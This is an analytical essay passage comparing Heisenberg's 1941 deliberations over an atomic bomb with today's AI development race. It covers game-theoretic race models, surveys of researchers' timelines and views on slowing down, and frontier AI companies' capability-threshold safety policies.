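Bohr's next actions also count against Heisenberg's argument. He escaped from Denmark in the autumn of 1943, and in London he learned enough to conclude that a bomb might be only months away. He joined the British team and almost immediately began to work for an international agreement. He wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, so that the countries could later negotiate its control. His meeting with Churchill on 16 May 1944 was a disaster. Roosevelt received him warmly in August, but then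 agreed with Churchill to have Bohr's activities investigated, and Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined.

Bohr sought an agreement only once he thought a bomb was close. By Heisenberg's reasoning, physicists had lost most of their influence by then, and Bohr's failure to get an agreement supports this. But a physicist who expects no bomb during the war has little reason to risk his life negotiating about one, so the difficulty that makes an agreement easier to keep can also make it seem unnecessary.

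### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers. Two rival sides each decide whether to try to build a bomb. A side that tries loses 10 and has a chance *p* of succeeding, whatever the other side does. A side gains 50 if only it succeeds and loses 200 if only its rival succeeds. If both succeed or neither does, neither side gains or loses anything beyond the 10 for trying.

If the rival refrains, trying is worth 50*p* − 10 and refraining is worth zero, so a side tries if *p* is above 0.20. If the rival tries, refraining is worth −200*p*. When both try, each side has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of being the only one to succeed, so trying is worth 50*p*(1 − *p*) − 200*p*(1 − *p*) − 10, or −150*p*(1 − *p*) − 10. Trying is then better than refraining if 50*p* + 150*p*² is more than 10, which is true when *p* is above about 0.14.

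| Chance of success | Trying while the rival refrains | Refraining while the rival tries | Both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −20 | −13.5 − 10 = −23.5 |
| 0.17 | 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 | −34 | −21.2 − 10 = −31.2 |
| 0.50 | 25 − 10 = 15 | −100 | −37.5 − 10 = −47.5 |

At 0.10, each side does better by refraining whatever the rival does, so they need no agreement. In the terms used here, they are not trying.

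At 0.17, each side wants to do whatever the other does. Trying loses 1.5 if the rival refrains, but reduces the expected loss from 34 to 31.2 if the rival tries. Both sides can refrain without enforcement if they trust each other. If they don't, both will try, and each will end up 31.2 worse off than if both had refrained.

At 0.50, trust is no longer enough, because a side that expects its rival to refrain can gain 15 by trying. Both sides would still much prefer that neither tried, since each loses 47.5 if both do. An agreement to refrain holds only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 15.

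In this example, Heisenberg's argument applies when the chance of success is between 0.14 and 0.20. The bomb is then hard enough that trust can lead both sides to refrain, but not so hard that neither would try anyway. The trust required rises steeply within this range. At 0.15, a side should refrain if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that its rival will, but at 0.17 it needs to be 65% sure, and at 0.19, 91% sure. In 1941 no physicist could have estimated the chance of success to within a few percentage points, so no government could have known that it was in this range.

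The range can also disappear. Suppose succeeding alone is worth 100 and the loss if only the rival succeeds is also 100. If the rival refrains, trying is worth 100*p* − 10. If both try, the possible gains and losses cancel out and each side loses the 10 it spent. A side that refrains while its rival tries loses 100*p* on average. So a side tries once *p* is above 0.10, whether or not it trusts its rival to refrain.

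The middle range exists only when each side fears the rival's success more than it values its own. If the rival also succeeds, a side's own success prevents a loss of 200 instead of bringing a gain of 50, so trying is more attractive when the rival is trying too. Frisch and Peierls reasoned this way when they recommended a British bomb mainly as protection against a German one. A government that mostly wants a bomb for its own advantage has no such range, so trusting its rival would not lead it to refrain.

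We can model Heisenberg's admission about Germany by returning to the original stakes and giving Germany a 5% chance of success and the United States 50%. Germany then does better by refraining whatever the Americans do. If the Americans try, they can expect to gain 15 and Germany to lose 100. An agreement to abstain would bring both to zero, leaving the Americans 15 worse off and Germany 100 better off, although Germany would have refrained anyway.

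Both governments in the example know *p*, but real governments had to learn it from their physicists, and this is where Heisenberg saw his influence. An adviser who thinks the chance is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.25 can change his government's decision by stressing one end of the range, without anyone else's agreement. But that prevents a bomb only if advisers on the other side also stress the low end. British advisers did the opposite because they feared what their German colleagues might be telling Hitler.

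### Models of AI races

Most published models of AI races assume that everyone will choose to build, and are used to study how careful each developer will be.

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for example, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards its rivals, so at an enmity of 1 it sees losing the race as being as bad as a disaster.

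Each team then chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices. The result depends on how much the teams know. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set at 1.5, which means that the largest possible advantage from capability is 1.5 times the advantage from dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
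|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, disaster is likelier when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead without losing the race, so if the top two teams are nearly level, the winner takes almost none. Armstrong and colleagues thought at the time that real developers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work.

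This gives some support to the idea that a hard and uncertain goal makes people more careful. But the teams in the model choose only once, can't watch and respond to each other, and can't decline to race. The model therefore can't show whether rivals would stop if they could see each other stopping.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which distance from the goal matters directly. Developers move through a number of rounds, earning a small income in each, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings, and in each round they may also be found out and lose that round's income. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

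In one of their settings, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 per round. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, 25 times the income. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and the income matters far more. Unsafe developers take over in short races unless the risk of a setback is high. In long races, safe developers and those who copy their rival's last move mostly do better.

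Han and colleagues consider short races in which unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones. They find that everyone would be better off if all developers were safe when the risk of a setback is above 33%. But developers who copy success turn to safety only when the risk is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they race unsafely even though they all lose by it, so regulation would help. Below 33%, forcing them to be safe would leave them worse off.

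This result is the closest to Heisenberg's intuition that a distant goal leaves room for good behaviour. In the model, however, developers behave well because they have an income to protect, and everyone knows how long the race is. A developer that expected a long race and then found that the goal was near would have the incentives of a short one. We therefore can't infer from safe conduct in long races what the same developers would do near the end.

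In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can slow down and respond to each other. The paper was prompted by proposals from the heads of AI companies to slow development of the most capable models. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves forward at its own steady pace. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends all their profits.

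The results fall into three ranges, as in the worked example. At low risk, the firms can only end up racing. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. At high risk, only keeping pace is stable. For two firms that are level, keeping pace is more profitable only if the danger of racing outweighs the growth they give up. Suppose racing would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year and keeping pace would raise them by 10%. The danger from racing would then have to equal a steady risk of disaster of about 10% a year.

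In this model, the level of danger separates the ranges, whereas in the worked example the chance of success did. Development costs the firms nothing directly, so its difficulty doesn't affect their choice. They hold back because a disaster would ruin whoever caused it along with everyone else. The two sides in 1941 had no such common interest, since an American bomb did not threaten Americans. In this respect AI developers may find it easier to refrain together than the physicists did, but only if they believe the danger is large. The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they could accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else.

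Several of these models differ on whether rivals should know more about each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities is harmful. In a 2024 model of international technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, uncertainty and competition can lead to too little investment in safety, according to Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep pace, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

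The disagreement is partly about how developers can use information about their rivals. A team that must choose its precautions once, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, can use information about a close rival only to cut corners, but a firm that can change course later can use it to check that the rival has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines this in a model where each firm decides when to stop for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, because a firm that stops may wait too long for its rival to follow.

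They then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. When that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. When it is weak, two rational firms will very rarely race forever. Faster detection does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped. When suspicion is moderate, slightly faster detection can therefore make an early stop harder to achieve, although fast enough detection makes it possible again.

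Heisenberg and Bohr had almost none of what these firms need to refrain together. Neither could check what the other side's physicists were doing, and after two years of war Bohr no longer trusted his old friend on this subject.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race with 338 people recruited online. Players competed in pairs, each representing a company, and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one and brought in more immediate income. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units. But a winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%,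 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. They also expected that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

In an unplanned analysis, the rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. Position in the race also mattered, though less clearly than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and depended on how the researchers set up the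 analysis. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the same estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of playing unsafe again.

If these patterns are real, they fit the middle range of the worked example, where each side does what it expects the other to do. They also suggest that a warning about danger may do little by itself once a rival has started cutting corners. But the players risked only their own winnings, while a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model harms all the firms. The players also could not talk, make an agreement or stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how carelessness spreads than about whether people can refrain together.

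### The appeal on mirror-image bacteria

Biologists have tried something close to what Heisenberg said he had in mind. Mirror-image bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In December 2024, the journal *Science* published "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", an appeal by 38 scientists with the biologist Kate Adamala as first author. They judged that making such bacteria was at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. They also thought the bacteria might do extraordinary harm to people, animals and plants.

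They asked that nobody create mirror-image bacteria unless compelling new evidence showed that the bacteria would not be so dangerous. They wrote that research with that aim should not be permitted and that funders should make clear they would not pay for it. Adamala and some other signatories had hoped to make mirror-image cells themselves but gave up that goal.

Scientists discussed the appeal at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Scientists have found it harder to agree on how much of the earlier research to restrict, since some of it could be useful in medicine and does not by itself produce an organism.

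The danger was still far off, which gave the biologists a reason to act early, while few careers and no large companies depended on the work. But they also had advantages that the physicists of 1941 lacked. They could argue in public, and their countries were not fighting each other. In the terms of the worked example, the only country to make the bacteria would gain little, and the bacteria would harm it as well as its rivals. The signatories who changed their plans come closer to restraint than Heisenberg did, because they gave up something they expected to become possible. Their appeal is still untested, because no laboratory yet has both the ability and the desire to make the bacteria.

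## Do AI researchers' beliefs about what is near change how willing they are to hold back?

In 1941, Heisenberg had to consider a dangerous capability, a rival who might get it first, a funder, a deadline, and people who could refuse. AI developers have a counterpart to each.

| | Germany, 1941 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | An atomic bomb | AI systems that could cause severe harm or take over AI research |
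| Rival | The United States and Britain | Other companies and, for the US government, China |
| Paymaster | Army Ordnance | Investors and customers |
| Deadline | About nine months for the army; the end of the war for everyone | A rival's next model or the next round of funding, with no final date |
| Who can say no | The army and ministers; physicists could mainly advise | Company heads, investors and governments; researchers can resign |

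AI systems become more capable step by step, unlike a bomb, which either works or doesn't. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about AI that improves AI. One, who worked at a frontier company, complained that people talk as if "one day somebody will try it and get it working", when the change is much more gradual. If so, developers may never reach an obvious moment to decide whether to hold back, and colleagues can disagree about whether they have already passed it.

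The German army had no use for a bomb that came after the war, so believing that a bomb was too far off was a reason not to pay for one. An AI company that believes dangerous AI is far off can still sell the models it makes in the meantime, so the belief gives it no reason to stop and may give it a reason to skip precautions. Heisenberg's reactor is a closer parallel to AI development than the bomb is, because he thought the reactor was worth building for its own sake.

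Frontier AI companies' sales do not cover all their spending. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Investors can refuse to fund the companies, but those who do fund them are paying for progress.

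AI researchers can refuse more safely than Heisenberg could. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and began warning about the technology. Several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026 after a leading researcher resigned from Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. An AI researcher's resignation can attract attention that Rotblat's did not, but the colleagues who stay can carry on with the work, as Rotblat's did at Los Alamos.

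In Germany, one army office could decide against a bomb for the whole country, but AI has many developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five companies has a 20% chance of judging a dangerous capability to be within reach and pursuing it. Each company then has an 80% chance of holding back, but if they judge independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their judgements are not independent and the chance that all five hold back would be higher.

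In 2022, Ord noted that the world was not on the brink of total war and that AI is not a weapon, and hoped that AI developers would therefore avoid an arms race. In a 2026 joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies described "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

### Four positions on when and what to do

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng carried on with AI research because the danger seemed distant, which is relaxation as defined earlier. He has remained sceptical of such fears and argued against a California safety bill in 2024. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which makes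 it harder to argue that the danger is distant.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to transform society slowly, but they draw a different conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that people and organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, however quickly laboratories improve it. They recommended strengthening society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, and opposed restricting powerful AI to a few developers. Their forecast is mainly about adoption, so fast progress inside laboratories does not refute it. Chan and colleagues, who expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, concede that experiments and supply chains could still hold back its effects. They also want governments to prepare society to adapt, so some people who expect rapid progress have taken up part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

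Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, think the danger is near enough to justify slowing down or stopping. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 both men signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026 they joined OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark in writing the paper by Chan and colleagues. In it they ask governments to develop ways to "steer and constrain" a rapid acceleration of AI, which is milder than a ban. Hinton and Bengio may not have softened their views, since a joint paper contains only what all its writers will sign.

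Others who thought powerful AI was near concluded that they should build it first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. They founded OpenAI with others that December. The founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI, later argued that if powerful AI was coming regardless, developers who cared about safety should be at the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take over AI development to stay ahead of China. Later that year a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

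By 2026 some of the people who had raced to build advanced AI were asking for a way to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that research. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted because he fears China would gain an advantage. The argument for building advanced AI first now comes partly from the government instead of the companies.

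The signatories asked for the option to slow down together but did not promise to stop building anything, so none of these requests is restraint as defined earlier. Some companies have since paused parts of their work, which is a separate matter from what their staff believe.

### Why a date does not settle the choice

Altman and Hinton could have agreed about when dangerous AI would arrive and still disagreed about what to do. Suppose a developer expects that if it continues, it will build a powerful system first, with a 15% chance of disaster. If it stops, a less careful rival might build the system instead, with a 20% chance of disaster. Stopping is safer if the rival is less than 75% likely to build it, since 75% of 20% is 15%. A researcher who thinks the rival is 90% likely to go ahead will want to continue, because stopping raises the risk from 15% to 18%, while one who thinks the likelihood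 is 50% will want to stop, because stopping lowers the risk to 10%.

This calculation doesn't include a date, but a near timeline may still raise *b* because it leaves less time to negotiate with the rival. A distant timeline leaves more time, but people who expect one often see nothing to negotiate about, as Bohr's case suggested. The calculation also depends on how dangerous the developer thinks its own system would be. If it thinks its system would be just as dangerous as the rival's, continuing never reduces the risk, however certain it is that the rival will go ahead.

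*AI as a Trojan horse race* compares AI development to several cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. If the horses hold enemy agents, a city gains nothing by bringing in the biggest one.

### Is the rival really racing?

The other uncertain quantity is *b*. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield warned people working on AI that they might badly overestimate it, and gave two American examples. Fear of a German bomb drove many Manhattan Project scientists, though Germany had no comparable programme. In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961 at the latest. Daniel Ellsberg helped plan for that danger as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force.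 In 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles.

Belfield feared that well-meaning researchers would one day become convinced of an "AGI gap". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The researchers might think that a dangerous opponent had a better than 10% chance of building it first, and campaign for a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year. If the opponent was not racing, they would only have brought the danger forward. He advised them to check that a rival was racing, to distrust secrecy, and to remember that a government cannot run such a programme without scientists.

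Belfield also thought the mood at RAND would be familiar to people in AI safety. Ellsberg and a colleague, then in their twenties, had not joined its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people in AI say the same about their own pensions. It is hard for a researcher to treat the timeline as an open question when everyone around them lives as if the danger is near.

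Commenting on the essay, a reader named Christian suspected hindsight bias, arguing that the physicists could not have known Germany had no bomb programme and had to weigh the possibility that Hitler would get a bomb first. Belfield agreed that their decision was defensible at the time, but pointed out that neither the bomb work nor the American missile build-up stopped when better information arrived, in 1944 and 1961 respectively. Another reader, Stefan, objected that Belfield had built his lessons on two cases that supported them and only briefly mentioned others that did not, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield accepted that his examples could not show whether overestimating or underestimating a rival was the more common mistake, and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale.

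Stefan's objection is more damaging, because a researcher who remembers only false alarms will set *b* too low. Belfield also simplified the German history by saying that Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942. According to Walker, Army Ordnance had made that decision months earlier. This does not affect Belfield's main point, since Germany was not running a crash programme on either account.

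In 2026 American AI companies are openly competing with each other, but it is harder to tell whether China is racing too. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues in 2025 that people in China did not believe in an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". That is one person's impression from more than a year ago. TechRadar reports that when the heads of American companies called for a slowdown, China described the call as a Cold War tactic. An official who suspects a trick will not take the call as evidence that the Americans would slow down. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

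### Researchers who changed their minds

People whose timelines have changed are useful evidence because we can see whether their stance changed too. When Hinton left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His public warnings began at the same time. He was also 75 and had no employer for the first time in a decade, so the new timeline may not have been the only reason. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Chadwick had reasoned similarly when he decided that a bomb was inevitable.

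Bengio likewise shortened his timeline in 2023, from decades or even centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic danger for years, but had found it hard to take them in because researchers want to feel good about their work. If he was right, his attachment to his work had helped make the danger seem remote, and his timeline was partly a result of that attachment. Michael Frayn suggested something similar about Heisenberg's missing calculation.

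Yann LeCun worked on the same problems as Hinton and Bengio for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, but he drew different conclusions from the same progress. He doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and he has put the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%.

The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still working at AI companies when they signed, though they saw a real risk that AI would outrun people's ability to control it. They wanted the tools for a coordinated slowdown to exist in case one was needed. Stephanie Chan, one of the signatories, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, no matter how often she updated her predictions.

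These examples suggest that a shorter timeline can make people more cautious, but we hear about such people because they announced their change of mind. A researcher who decided in 2023 that powerful AI was near and joined a frontier company to help build it had no reason to say so publicly.

### What surveys of researchers have found

The largest survey on timelines is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, about 35% chose slower than the current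 speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Researchers were therefore almost evenly divided on whether to speed up or slow down, even after the forecast for outperforming humans at every task had shortened.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' concern that the survey may have been biased towards alarm from the start. Grace and colleagues had compared response rates across groups and found them similar for most. That is some evidence against a skewed sample, but it doesn't show whether the wording of the questions pushed respondents towards gloomy answers.

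The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Existential danger was not their main answer. This is compatible with surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, because a researcher whose main worry is something else may still give a worrying number.

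In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents. Some 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 70% opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 46% must have held both opinions. This is consistent with people seeing little reason to hold back from something they think is out of reach, but it does not show that one opinion led to the other.

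*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to the question. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and 111 took part. He defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Among participants, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Either they thought the danger was distant but still worth researchers' concern, or they read one of the statements loosely.

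Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. People's preferred dates were strongly related to how serious they thought the risk was. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool wanted AGI sooner than those who expected it to develop drives of its own. Field did not ask when people expected AGI to arrive. The closest item was the statement about AGI being too far away, but it combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry, and he left it out of his diagram of the strongest links between beliefs and preferred dates.

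Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. The researchers were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One company researcher feared that an early limit would turn out to be "not that big of a deal" and would only ban useful progress. Almost all favoured more openness about what companies are doing. The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

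Newer forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). The panel is broader than a survey of AI researchers. Only 63 of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were computer scientists, and the others were economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when there would be AGI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, for at most five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI existed. The median forecast for when it would arrive, if that happened, was 2050. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance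 by 2050.

In the next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Anyone who believes this has a reason to want slower progress, but could also accept the higher risk for the sake of the benefits, and the forecasts don't show which the experts would choose. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

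Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That share looks much larger than the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023, but the two questions differ. A person can want frontier companies to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medicine. The comparison also depends on who answered each question.

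None of these surveys reports whether the researchers who expect dangerous AI soonest are the ones who most want to slow down. They report researchers' timelines and their views on slowing down separately.

### Why a correlation would not show cause

If a survey did find such a relationship, employers' hiring choices could have created it. Researchers at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a survey. Of 1,000 researchers, half think dangerous AI is near. In both halves, 40% want a slowdown, so beliefs about timing have no effect on what people want. The companies then hire half of those who think it is near and don't want a slowdown, and a tenth of everyone else.

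| | At the companies | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Near, wants a slowdown | 20 | 180 |
| Near, does not | 150 | 150 |
| Distant, wants a slowdown | 20 | 180 |
| Distant, does not | 30 | 270 |
| Share wanting a slowdown among those who say "near" | 12% | 55% |
| Share wanting a slowdown among those who say "distant" | 40% | 40% |

A survey of company staff would wrongly suggest that near timelines make people eager to race, and a survey of everyone else would wrongly suggest that they make people cautious. Hiring alone produced the pattern in both groups.

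People may also adopt the timeline that suits their work. Sceptics in the interviews said that frontier companies have a reason to exaggerate what is coming because they depend on investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, because talk of such ideas can hurt their reputation or funding. One said that a colleague who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. A professor who says "decades" and an engineer who says "three years" may each be repeating what their colleagues usually say. Company researchers replied that they had seen earlier objections fail up close, though both explanations could be true of the same person.

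A more general belief could also shape both answers. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary tool may expect slow change and see no need for a slowdown, without basing one opinion on the other.

An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly choosing whose timelines to change, and Field tried something close to this. He gave each participant one of four texts, including an extract from Aschenbrenner's vivid account of AI in the near future and a magazine article that did not mention AGI. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people, or about 22 per text, reached the final third of the survey, so he could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also likely to affect people much less than watching a model do their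 own job.

The expert panel could provide better evidence because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) answered the same question twice about how much AI would matter by 2040. Their expectations rose on average, though 74% of participants moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. If the institute also asked each time whether they wanted development to slow down, it could compare people whose timelines had shortened with people whose timelines had not. Hiring could no longer explain the result, though a new model might still change both their timelines and their views on slowing down.

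## What do AI companies do with a finding that a danger has not been reached?

Nobody has to act on a researcher's timeline, but the companies that build frontier models also make a narrower assessment, of what a particular model can already do, and they have said in advance how they will act on the result. If a company finds that its model has not reached a dangerous capability, it carries on with its work.

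### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three follow much the same procedure. The company names a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold that describes how capable a model would have to be to make that danger severe. It then tests its new model and has experts interpret the results. If they judge the model to be below the threshold, the company can continue training it or release it with existing safeguards. Otherwise, the company must add stronger safeguards first. It repeats this process for the next model.

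OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that has reached "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical" it also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A finding that a model has not reached "High" therefore permits release, and a finding that it has not reached "Critical" permits development to continue as before. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards are needed. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to meet Californian and European law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

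Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, most recently in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) writes that it applies safety measures before a model reaches such a level, which leaves some room for a late or mistaken finding. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds the latest version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

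A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if the model had passed a threshold and the company had put stronger safeguards in place. Someone at Anthropic had to decide what counted as sufficiently far. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force since July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) has rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them, as well as an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

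Not every developer has said under what conditions it would halt development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier comparison of twelve companies' policies, found such conditions in eight.

When tests are unclear, a company's decision depends on what it has to prove. Suppose its experts think there is a 15% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards only once it has shown that a danger exists will go ahead, while one that has to rule the danger out first will not. Fermi and Szilard disagreed in the same way about a 10% chance of a chain reaction. OpenAI has used the stricter rule at least once. It had rated its earlier models High for cyberattacks, but said of a newer one that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

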